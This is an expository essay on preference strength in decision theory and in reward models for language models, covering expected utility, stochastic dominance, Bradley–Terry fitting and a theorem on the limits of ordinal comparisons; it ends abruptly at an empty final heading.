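# Preference strength: why it matters for choice under uncertainty and for learned preference models

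## Preference order, preference strength and learned preference models

Preference strength is how much a person prefers one option to another. Two people can rank a set of options identically and still differ in how strongly they prefer one to another. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether anyone can measure preference strength and whether a theory of choice needs it. Both questions have come back in machine learning, where engineers fit models to records of people choosing between two options. Those records usually include which option each person chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

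Suppose Ruth and Omar both prefer a week at the coast in sunshine (A) to a week at home (B), and prefer B to a week at the coast in rain (C). Ruth is fond of her garden, so for her B is much closer to A than to C. Omar finds a week at home almost as dreary as a rainy week at the coast. On a scale where A is 1 and C is 0, Ruth might place B at 0.7 and Omar might place it at 0.2. The shared end points are a convention. They don't mean that Ruth enjoys sunshine exactly as much as Omar does, and nothing below depends on comparing one person's feelings with another's.

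### Numbers that carry only the order

A preference order specifies which of any two options a person prefers, but not by how much. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe it as the answers to a long questionnaire. For each pair of options, the person ticks a box to say that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. The model deliberately leaves out remarks about intensity that people also make, such as "I slightly prefer a to b". Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, uses the same questionnaire and counts the neglect of intensity among his particularly important assumptions.

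The answers must also cover every pair and be transitive, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Real people's answers often aren't transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions about nine holiday packages online, and by April 2018 only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity. Some violations came from the wording alone. Almost everyone was indifferent between two descriptions of the same Paris weekend that listed its features in a different order, yet many compared the two descriptions differently with a third package. So even a preference order without strengths is an idealisation, and any model of recorded comparisons has to allow for some inconsistency.

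A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option gets a higher number and equally desirable options get the same one. With finitely many options, such a function always exists. Osborne and Rubinstein's proof builds one by assigning 1 to the worst option, 2 to the worst of the remainder, and so on. This gives C = 1, B = 2 and A = 3 for both Ruth and Omar, since the procedure uses only the order of their preferences.

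Applying any increasing transformation to a utility function, meaning any rule that always gives larger numbers larger results, produces another utility function for the same preferences. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. Rubinstein says that in a function built to fit an existing order, "only relative order has meaning". He contrasts this with cases where the preferences are based on an existing number. If someone prefers the taller of any two basketball players, height represents her preferences, but height in centimetres means something more than a ranking.

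Economists once assumed that utility was a real quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons because nobody could accurately measure that quantity. His argument was about measurement, so it leaves open whether people's preferences differ in strength and whether those strengths would be useful to know.

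### Numbers whose differences mean something

Cardinal utility is a set of numbers whose differences we can compare. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning preference strength from human feedback, defines strength as the utility of one item minus the utility of the other. Ruth's preference for A over B then has strength 0.3, and her preference for B over C has strength 0.7. These add up to 1, the strength of her preference for A over C. This additivity is a substantive assumption, because someone could report three strengths that don't add up, and then no single scale would fit them.

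To see how much more a cardinal scale contains, we can transform Ruth's numbers in two ways. The first is to square them, which preserves their order as long as none are negative. The second is to multiply them by 50 and add 10, which changes only the unit and the zero point.

| | Ruth's numbers | Squared | Times 50, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.49 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
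| Step from B up to A | 0.3 | 0.51 | 15 |
| Step from C up to B | 0.7 | 0.49 | 35 |
| Lower step divided by upper step | 2.33 | 0.96 | 2.33 |

The order A, B, C is the same in all three columns, but squaring changes the relative size of the steps. In the first column, the step from C to B is more than twice the step from B to A. After squaring, it is slightly the smaller of the two. If Ruth's numbers were merely ordinal, the first and second columns would describe her equally well, and "B is closer to A than to C" would depend only on which numbers were chosen. Changing the zero and the unit makes both steps fifty times as large but keeps their ratio at 2.33.

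Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale, but "this rise was twice that rise" is either true on both or false on both. Similarly, with a cardinal scale we can say that B lies 70% of the way from C to A, but not that B is 70% as good as A, because that second figure would be 75% in the last column.

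Some measures of preference fall between an order and a full cardinal scale. Rubinstein sets his students an exercise in which the questionnaire has five boxes instead of three, adding "I very much prefer x" and "I very much prefer y". If the answers satisfy a stricter version of transitivity, each option can be given a number so that a preferred option's number is always higher, and a very much preferred option's number is always higher by more than 1. These numbers give some information about strength, but much less than Ruth's 0.7.

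### Lotteries and expected utility

So far every outcome has been certain. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to 1. Osborne and Rubinstein, for example, count a holiday with uncertain weather as a lottery. Ruth is therefore choosing between a lottery over A and C if she goes to the coast and the certainty of B if she stays at home.

The usual theory of how to choose between lotteries has her attach a number u to each outcome, weight each number by the probability of its outcome, and add up. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

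EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and she should choose the lottery for which this sum is largest. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of sunshine. With A at 1 and C at 0, the trip has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Staying at home gives B for certain, which Ruth puts at 0.7, so by this rule she should stay.

The numbers in the formula are cardinal. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how they rank lotteries, and that two sets of numbers that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in these ways. The calculation for Ruth assumed that the number expressing how strongly she prefers B is also the number the formula requires. Both have been called "cardinal utility", but they may not be the same.

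### Learning scores from recorded choices

Expected utility theory starts with numbers and derives choices from them. A learned preference model instead starts with choices people have already made. Engineers fit the model, a function that gives each option a score, to those choices. They can then use the difference between two options' scores to predict a choice nobody has recorded.

To get from scores to choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If s(x) and s(y) are the scores of options x and y, the probability that a person chooses x is

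P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%, so each further point raises the probability by less than the one before.

Now suppose a travel company asks ten customers to choose between A and B, and seven choose A. It asks ten others to choose between B and C, and nine choose B. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these choices most probable. For the first group, the probability that seven particular people choose A and the other three choose B is P⁷(1 − P)³, which is largest when P is 0.7. By the formula, P is 0.7 when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. By the same reasoning, B's score is higher than C's by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.20. If C's score is 0, then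 B's is 2.20 and A's is 3.04.

The company never asked anyone to compare A with C, but A's fitted score is 3.04 higher than C's, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% that a customer chooses A.

These scores contain more than an order. Adding 5 to all of them would not change any prediction, but doubling them would raise the predicted share of customers who choose A over B from 70% to about 84%, which no longer fits the data. The differences therefore look like preference strengths, although the company recorded only choices. Reading them as strengths assumes that how often people choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that it often doesn't.

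A short list of scores is enough for three options. With millions of possible options, most pairs will never be compared, so the score has to come from a formula that takes a description of the option as its input. Kaufmann and colleagues, like most people in the field, use a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable parameters. Adjusting the parameters to fit one comparison also shifts the scores of similar options, and the network can score an option that has never appeared in a comparison. This matters because repeated questions like the travel company's are rare in practice. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for any given pair, and one choice isn't enough to estimate a frequency. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that, without a separate record of strength, all the model's information about strength has to come from generalising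 across different comparisons.

Developers of language models use scores from learned preference models in training. Annotators choose between two replies to the same prompt, and a preference model, called a reward model, is fitted to these choices. The developers then adjust the language model to raise the average score of its replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

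### Two claims about strength

Kaufmann and colleagues make two separate claims in their abstract, that preference strength is crucial for decisions under uncertainty and that it is crucial for preference models to generalise.

The claim about uncertainty is that a person who doesn't know how her options will turn out needs preference strength, and not just the order, to choose well. It assumes that she ought to rank lotteries by a rule that depends on the distances between outcomes, as expected utility does, and that her preference strengths supply those distances. The claim is about what a good choice requires, and it doesn't depend on data or learning. If true, it applies to Ruth even when she is deciding about her holiday alone, with perfect knowledge of her own mind.

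The claim about prediction is that a model learned from comparisons will predict new comparisons better if its training data include some signal of preference strength. This assumes that people's choices reflect an underlying score, that the signal tracks differences in that score closely enough to be informative, and that the model can apply what it learns about one pair to another. Kaufmann and colleagues expect the benefit even in tasks without uncertainty, where the best choice depends only on the order of the outcomes. In such tasks, strength only helps the model learn the order from fewer comparisons, and the size of the gain has to be determined by experiment.

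Someone can therefore accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who thinks expected utility is the wrong rule for choosing between lotteries could still collect strength ratings because they improve a model's predictions. Another person could find every available strength signal too noisy to improve a model, but still think that Ruth needs to know how much she would mind the rain when she looks at the forecast.

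## Why the order alone does not settle choices under uncertainty

The argument that Ruth needs more than her preference order when she looks at the forecast has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ruth does not know which outcome her choice will bring.
2. She ought to choose the lottery with the highest expected utility.
3. Her preference order leaves open how large the differences in utility between the outcomes are.
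4. So, for many pairs of lotteries, her preference order leaves open which one she ought to choose.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the argument with an AI system that can choose between a risky action, whose result is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one, whose result is always mediocre. If the good result is only slightly better than the mediocre one, the safe action may be the right choice. If it is much better, the risk may be worth taking. The premise about expected utility is the easiest to dispute, since several rules for choosing between lotteries do not assume it. Anyone who accepts it can work out exactly which choices the order does not settle, and how much expected utility is lost by getting a strength wrong.

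### The probability at which the choice turns

Suppose the forecast improves to a 70% chance of sunshine. Ruth can stay at home and have B for certain, or she can go to the coast for a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Ruth, Omar and their friend Lena all prefer A to B and B to C, so on the scale where A is 1 and C is 0, the trip now has an expected utility of 0.7 for each of them. Whether they should go depends on where they put B. Ruth puts it at 0.7, so the two options are equally good for her. Omar puts it at 0.2 and should go. Lena, who likes a week at home nearly as much as a sunny week at the coast, puts it at 0.9 and should stay.

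For any probability p of sunshine, going is better when

p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C) > u(B)

which rearranges to

p > (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

The right-hand side is the distance from C to B on the scale, as a fraction of the distance from C to A. The threshold probability is therefore 0.2 for Omar, 0.7 for Ruth and 0.9 for Lena.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) runs this calculation backwards, following a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In its example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. If she values lotteries by their expected utility, Bangkok's utility must lie three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Finding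 that figure requires only her preference or indifference between pairs of options, but one option in each pair is a lottery. Bangkok's position can therefore be worked out from how she ranks lotteries over the three outcomes, but not from how she ranks the outcomes alone.

Putting ordinal numbers into the expected utility formula doesn't solve the problem. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and a second gives equal chances of outcomes with utilities of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. The numbers that Osborne and Rubinstein's procedure gave to the holidays, C = 1, B = 2 and A = 3, have the same problem. With these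 numbers, the trip has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, compared with 2 for staying at home, so by this calculation even Lena should go. But the equal steps place B halfway between C and A, which Lena's preference order doesn't justify.

### What a wrong strength costs

If Lena assumes that B lies at 0.5, she goes to the coast, choosing a lottery worth 0.7 to her over an option worth 0.9. She gives up 0.2 in expectation, a fifth of the difference in value between a rainy week and a sunny one, though she may be lucky with the weather. Omar can make the same assumption without losing anything, because his actual value for B, 0.2, is also below 0.7, so he would choose the coast either way.

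A mistake about B's position causes a loss only when the probability of sunshine lies between the assumed position and the true one. The loss is the distance from that probability to the true position. For Lena, it is close to 0.4, the full size of her mistake, when the chance of sunshine is just above 50%, and it falls to zero as the chance approaches 90%. If she faced every forecast from 0% to 100% equally often, her average loss would be half the square of her mistake, or 0.4² / 2 = 0.08. Assuming 0.7 instead of 0.5 would halve the mistake and cut the average loss to 0.02. A rough estimate of B's position therefore removes most of the loss, which is useful if strengths are hard to measure.

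### Which choices the order does settle

Some choices need no strengths. A 70% chance of A with C otherwise is better than a 60% chance of A with C otherwise, wherever B lies. To find all the choices of this kind, list the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let L(i) be the probability that lottery L gives xᵢ or something better. The utility of whichever outcome occurs equals the utility of the worst outcome plus all the steps up from there. The step from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ is among them whenever the outcome is xᵢ or better, which has probability L(i). So the expected utility of L is

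EU(L) = u(x₁) + Σᵢ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × L(i)

where i runs from 2 to n. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) uses a sum of the same form for gambles over money. Subtracting the corresponding sum for another lottery M removes u(x₁):

EU(L) − EU(M) = Σᵢ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × [L(i) − M(i)]

The preference order guarantees that every utility step in this sum is positive, but it does not determine the sizes of the steps. If L is at least as likely as M to reach every level, and more likely to reach at least one of them, then no term is negative and at least one is positive, so L is better whatever the sizes of the steps. Suppose instead that L is more likely to give xᵢ or better, while M is more likely to give xⱼ or better. Then L has the higher expected utility if the step up to xᵢ is large enough compared with the others, and M does if the step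 up to xⱼ is large enough. Both sets of utilities fit the same order, so the order can't settle this choice.

The order alone settles the choice between two lotteries when one dominates the other, a relation economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery L dominates lottery M when L is at least as likely as M to reach every outcome level, and more likely to reach at least one. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) interprets dominance as unanimity among all the people who prefer more to less and rank lotteries by expected utility. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) applies this to a planner who distributes goods by lottery and knows only each person's preference order. The planner can confidently compare two lotteries on a person's behalf exactly when one dominates the other.

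In Ruth's case, staying at home is certain to give B or better and has no chance of giving A. The trip has a 70% chance of each. Writing b for B's position, the trip's advantage is b × (0.7 − 1) + (1 − b) × (0.7 − 0), which comes to 0.7 − b. It is behind on the lower step and ahead on the upper one, so neither option dominates. Suppose a travel agent also offers three packages, each of which could turn out as well as A, B or C:

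| Package | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of B or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Green | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Blue | 40% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Nobody with this preference order should take Green, because Red gives a higher chance of A and a higher chance of B or better. The order alone does not determine the choice between Red and Blue. Compared with Blue, Red's chance of A is ten percentage points higher, but its chance of B or better is ten points lower, so Red is better only when B's utility is below 0.5. Omar should therefore take Red, and Ruth and Lena should take Blue.

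The order alone tends to settle fewer choices as the number of outcomes grows. With two outcomes, one of any two different lotteries dominates the other. If every list of probabilities is equally likely, the chance that one of two random lotteries over n outcomes dominates the other is 2/n, which is two thirds for three outcomes and 20% for ten. This is because a random lottery over n outcomes amounts to n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from largest to smallest, which serve as L(2) to L(n). If the numbers from two lotteries L and M are combined and read from largest to smallest, L dominates M when the numbers read so far never include more from M than from L. By a classical result about counting votes, this happens in 1/n of the possible arrangements, and M dominates L in another 1/n. Real choices aren't random, but people probably discard dominated options quickly and deliberate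 over the rest, which would make dominance even rarer among the choices they find hard.

When the outcomes are sums of money, dominance can settle more choices. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) considers someone whose wealth also depends on large risks unrelated to the gambles on offer. For any finite set of gambles, there is some background risk that, when added to each of them, makes a gamble with a higher average payment dominate one with a lower average. Anyone who faces such a risk and respects dominance should then choose by the average payment, without asking how much more she would value the larger sums. But this requires adding dollars from different sources. Ruth's holidays are not amounts, so she cannot add them in this way or calculate an average from their order.

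### One choice for several cases

Preference strength can also matter when we know what each option would lead to in each case, but not which case will arise. Suppose Ruth must book one of two cottages months ahead, before she knows what the weather will be. One has a terrace, which she would prefer in sunshine, and the other has a library, which she would prefer in rain.

By the rule of expected utility, the terrace is the better booking when

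P(sun) × (strength of her preference for the terrace in sun) > P(rain) × (strength of her preference for the library in rain)

Suppose the chance of sunshine is 60%, and she prefers the terrace in sun with a strength of 0.1 and the library in rain with a strength of 0.5. Multiplying each strength by the probability of that weather gives 0.06 for the terrace and 0.20 for the library, so she should book the library. If the strengths are swapped, the results are 0.30 and 0.04, and she should book the terrace, even though her preference in each kind of weather is the same. She could choose without knowing the strengths only if one option were better in both sun and rain.

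Developers of language models have the same problem with a very large number of cases, because they release one model and users send it prompts of every kind. Their training data usually contain only orders, because people find these easier to supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that people can reliably tell which of two replies is better but cannot give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score.

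### Whitfill and Slocum's theorem

Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a rule that assigns to every prompt a probability distribution over replies. A developer has preferences over whole models and must pick one from a feasible set, the models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the one she started with. Her data are comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. They prove that no algorithm can find her most preferred feasible model from any amount of such data for every feasible set and every preference she might have. The preferences are all hers, so the problem doesn't come from combining different people's views.

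The proof applies a general test from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Data are sufficient for a decision only if any two sets of values that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. Suppose the feasible set contains just two models, which differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. One model gives the better medical answer and the other writes the better poem. A hospital and a publisher agree about which reply is better in every pair, including these, but the hospital prefers the first model and the publisher prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, however many they supply, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

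Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. On the other two, the second model has better spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is better overall by 99.6.

To justify adding up gains across prompts in this way, they use subjective expected utility, a theory of choice between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Ruth's cottage is an act and the weather is a state. For a developer, the model is the act, the prompt is the state and the reply is the outcome. The theory usually includes an assumption that a person values an outcome equally in every state, but for language models this would mean that a reply is equally good whatever the question. Whitfill and Slocum therefore use the state-dependent version, which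 drops the assumption. They also require the developer's preferences to satisfy four conditions. Completeness and transitivity are familiar from the questionnaire. Continuity rules out a model so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them she prefers. These four conditions hold exactly when there is a number r(x, y) for each reply y to each prompt x such that she ranks models by

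V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that model π gives reply y to prompt x. The formula has no separate term for how often users send a prompt, so r has to absorb it. A difference between two replies can be large because the prompt is common or because a lot depends on the answer. A developer can look up how common a prompt is in her logs, but they won't tell her how much depends on it.

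A second result gives the freedom that remains in r. Two functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models alike exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some numbers b(x). The zero point can be different for each prompt, because every model has to answer every prompt and so receives the same additions. The unit a must be the same for all of them. This is where the hospital and the publisher differ, since the hospital multiplies differences between medical answers by more. In the proof, their agreement on each prompt even extends to lotteries over replies. They could both hold that a certain answer lies 70% of the way from the worst answer to the best one and still want different models. A rating scale that starts afresh with every prompt would therefore not solve the problem, because the developer needs strengths that she can compare between prompts.

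### What the theorem assumes

If every conceivable model were feasible, the developer could choose the one that gives the best reply to each prompt, and could identify it from enough comparisons. A problem arises only when improving one reply makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs while training a model with direct preference optimisation, a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples, and 27% of them ended with a worse fit than at the start. This training run therefore worsened the fit on some prompts while improving it on others, although a better procedure might have worsened fewer.

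The theorem also concerns algorithms that must succeed for every possible preference. An algorithm that weights all prompts equally will find the right model for a developer who cares about them equally, and improving a model is easier than finding the best one. *GOPO* (2026) presents a training method that uses the ranks of replies and ignores the sizes of their rewards, on the principle that ranks can be enough for improvement. This is compatible with the theorem. But when a gain on one prompt means a loss on another, a rank-based method still trades one off against the other, using weights the developer did not choose.

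Whitfill and Slocum say their result covers any algorithm "relying solely on ordinal comparisons", but they prove it only for comparisons between replies to the same prompt. If the developer could also ask whether it is better to correct the medical error or the two slips of style, the answer would settle which model to use without measuring the strength of any preference. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour determine the total reward of each course, up to the choice of zero and unit. Comparing whole models is hard in practice, since Whitfill and Slocum estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two of them. Questions that compare replies across a few prompts would take much less time, so the theorem is partly an argument for asking such questions.

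The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the frequencies of choices carry no usable information. It treats each recorded choice as the one correct answer about which reply is better, so asking again would add nothing. Real annotators are inconsistent, which can be informative. The travel company could fit a difference of 0.85 between A and B only because three of its ten customers chose B. If all ten had chosen A, a larger difference would always have fitted better than a smaller one, so the company would have learned only the order.

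*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that the logistic function turns every difference in total reward into a different probability of choice. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a complete set of choice probabilities therefore determines all these differences, and with them the best policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude, counterintuitively, that such noisy comparisons contain more information about rewards than error-free ones, which are insufficient whenever the environment involves chance. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if people compare short stretches of behaviour by total reward and never make a mistake, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

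If choices are noisy, the hospital's data and the publisher's data might differ. The hospital would choose the better medical answer more consistently, provided that both are equally prone to error on every prompt. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise, as well as on unlimited data. Suppose the score difference behind a choice is the strength of the preference multiplied by a factor for how consistently people judge that kind of prompt. If 95% of annotators choose one reply, the difference is about 3, which could come from a strength of 3 and a factor of 1, or from a strength of 0.3 and a factor of 10. A constant factor harmlessly changes the unit, but if the factor varies between prompts, each prompt has its own unit again, and the hospital and the publisher cannot be distinguished by how often they choose each reply.

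Whitfill and Slocum think that preference strength varies a great deal. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with it, and accurate health information over dangerous advice, but the second choice matters far more. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for the better reply, assuming that a dollar is worth the same whatever the prompt.

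## Choosing with the order only, or with partly known strength

The argument that Ruth needs preference strengths depends on the premise that she ought to maximise expected utility. Anyone who rejects that premise still has to offer her another way to choose between lotteries, and several rules need only her preference order. Ruth, Omar and Lena have the same order, so such a rule must give all three the same advice about a 70% chance of sunshine. If the advice is to go, Lena loses 0.2 in expected utility by following it, and if the advice is to stay, Omar loses 0.5. Defenders of these rules don't accept expected utility as the standard, so it is fairer to look at what else the rules recommend.

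### The worst outcome or the middle one

Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The trip could end in C, and a week at home can't be worse than B, so Ruth should stay home. She should stay even if the chance of sunshine is 99%, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, report nearly unanimous support for maximin when someone has a complete order and no information about probabilities. They think that using maximin when such information is available means willingly ignoring it. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, repeats the common complaint that people who followed maximin would never invest or drive.

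Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that uses probabilities without needing preference strengths. The person lists each lottery's outcomes from worst to best and adds up their probabilities in that order. The α-quantile is the outcome at which the running total first reaches α, and the person chooses the lottery with the best α-quantile. When α is 0.5, the α-quantile is the median. For the trip, the running total is 30% at C and 100% at A, so the median is A, which is better than B, and Ruth should go. If she uses an α of 0.3 or less, the quantile is C and she should stay. Rostek treats α as a measure of a person's tolerance for bad outcomes, with maximin as the lowest setting.

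Manski proves that this rule requires only the preference order. Squaring Ruth's utilities changes the median outcome's utility, but the same outcome remains the median.

In a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, someone using an α-quantile should gamble whenever the chance of A is above 1 − α, whatever A, B and C are. If the bad outcome is a fatal car crash instead of rain, the order is still A, B, C, so under the median rule a person should accept a 30% chance of dying for a 70% chance of a sunny week. With a low enough α, she would refuse, but she has to apply the same α to trivial risks too. With α at 0.01, she should refuse the trip unless the chance of sunshine is above 99%, even if the only risk is rain.

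No set of utilities would reproduce this behaviour. Someone who maximised expected utility and always switched at 50% would have to put B's utility halfway between those of A and the rainy week, and also halfway between those of A and the crash. Both can be true only if the rainy week and the crash are equally bad.

The median rule also leaves too many ties. The travel agent's Red, Green and Blue packages all have B as their median, so under the rule Ruth should be indifferent between them, even though Red dominates Green. Manski regards this as a weakness and suggests breaking ties with further quantiles. At 0.25, Red and Blue still give B but Green gives C, which eliminates Green. To separate Red and Blue, Ruth has to pick another quantile. Red wins at 0.55 and Blue wins at 0.15, so the result depends on which one she picks.

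Manski also studies a rule, dating back at least to 1930, that picks the option most likely to give an outcome above a fixed threshold. Under this rule, Ruth should stay at home if she only wants to avoid a rainy week at the coast, but go if she will settle for nothing less than sunshine there. The rule needs a threshold as well as an order, and the order doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

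Rostek reports that Chambers (2009) proved quantile rules are essentially the only purely ordinal rules that never rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it.

### The option more likely to turn out better

Another rule compares two options case by case and picks the one that is more likely to turn out better. The trip turns out better than a week at home if the sun shines, which has a 70% chance, so by this rule Ruth should go. When the outcome of B is certain, this rule always gives the same result as the median rule, including in the car crash example. The two rules can differ when both options are uncertain.

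Suppose the travel agent offers three mystery packages and rolls one fair die to determine what each of them contains:

| Roll | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 or 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 or 6 | C | A | B |

North turns out better than South on a roll of 1 to 4, South turns out better than West on a 1, 2, 5 or 6, and West turns out better than North on a 3 to 6. Each of these has a probability of 2/3. So Ruth should swap West for South, South for North, and North for West. If she pays a small fee for each swap, she ends up with the package she started with and less money. Each package gives A, B and C with equal probability, so expected utility, the median rule and maximin all make her indifferent between them.

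In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) give a similar example with six states of the world and three acts, in which each act beats the next with probability 5/9. They compare it to Condorcet's voting paradox, where a majority prefers the first candidate to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They are interested in qualitative decision theory, where the goal is to choose without numbers for either utility or probability. The more-likely-better rule suits this goal because it only requires a person to judge which of two events is more likely.

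To rule out circles, they then keep the rule, require strict preference between acts to be transitive, and add several standard axioms from Leonard Savage's theory of choice, along with at least three outcomes of different rank. They prove that, under these conditions, an event judged more likely than each of two others, and unable to occur together with either, must also be judged more likely than the two combined. Ordinary probabilities often violate this. With a 40% chance of sun, 30% of cloud and 30% of rain, sun is more likely than either alternative but less likely than "cloud or rain".

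Someone who judges likelihood in this way, and can rank all the states, will in effect bet that the most plausible state is the true one. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the result with Savage's omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a separate cup, or throw it away. Using the cup means having to wash it, but it saves the omelette if the egg is rotten. Under the rule, he should use the bowl if the egg is more likely to be fresh and throw the egg away if it is more likely to be rotten. Most cooks with serious doubts about an egg would use the cup, but the rule never prefers it, because in each state one of the other acts has a slightly better result.

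Dubois and colleagues prefer a pessimistic rule that generalises maximin and does recommend the cup when the cook has little idea about the egg. Roughly, a bad outcome counts against an act only if the state that leads to it is plausible enough. This requires a common scale for plausibility and preference. Ruth would have to say whether rain is implausible enough to ignore, given how good B is. Her preference order doesn't determine the answer, so the theory needs something very like B's position on a scale.

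### Reasons for accepting the price

Manski makes a modest case for order-only rules such as quantile rules. He would count behaviour as rational if it is consistent with some preference order over probability distributions, and he considers expected utility just one tightly specified model of such behaviour. He doesn't claim that quantile rules are better than expected utility or describe real choices more accurately.

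Rostek gives more positive reasons for choosing by the median instead of the average. An average can depend heavily on a few extreme, improbable outcomes, while a median usually doesn't. Some outcomes, such as careers or school grades, can be ranked but have no meaningful distance between them, so any average would depend on arbitrary numbers. A planner whose decision affects many people may also want a rule that assumes only that they prefer more to less.

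The point about categories is convincing when strengths don't exist or nobody can find them out. It is less convincing for Lena, who knows that she would hardly miss the sunny week. Insensitivity to extremes makes sense when the extreme value is probably an error in income data, but it is reckless when the extreme outcome is a car crash. Rostek herself advises against quantile rules for decisions where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and notes that they don't capture a preference for diversification. People can choose consistently without strengths, so the premise about expected utility is a real assumption. But rejecting it in favour of an order-only rule means ignoring how bad C is, which most people would want to take into account.

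### Picking the best of several options

If Ruth knew what the weather would be, she would need only her order of the holidays to choose the best one on offer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) apply this reasoning to reward models in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. One way to use a reward model is to score several replies that a language model has written to the same prompt, then keep the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same reply on top. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order.

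This gives them more freedom in how to train it. A Bradley–Terry model is fitted to give accurate choice probabilities, which they suggest may be harder than getting the order right. They instead train an ordinary classifier on individual replies from the recorded comparisons to predict whether each one won or lost, and use its output as the score.

Their argument doesn't apply when someone has to average the scores, because changing the scores while keeping their order can still reverse which average is higher, as it did for the two gambles with ordinal utilities. Two reward models that agree on every comparison can therefore produce different results when developers train a language model to raise its average reward.

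Sun and colleagues also apply the argument to contextual bandits, problems in which a system observes a situation and picks one action for it. Knowing the order of preferences is enough if the system can pick the best action for each situation separately. But preference strength matters if improving the choice in one situation makes the choice in another worse, as in the hospital and publisher examples.

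Even for simple selection, preference strength determines how bad a mistake is. Two reward models may each order 95% of pairs correctly, and so get the same accuracy score, even if one makes mistakes about spelling and the other about dangerous medical advice. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two replies are close in value. If the model's mistakes follow the same pattern, most of them will be minor, but that depends on how consistently the pairs with more at stake are easier to judge.

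### One comparison of strengths

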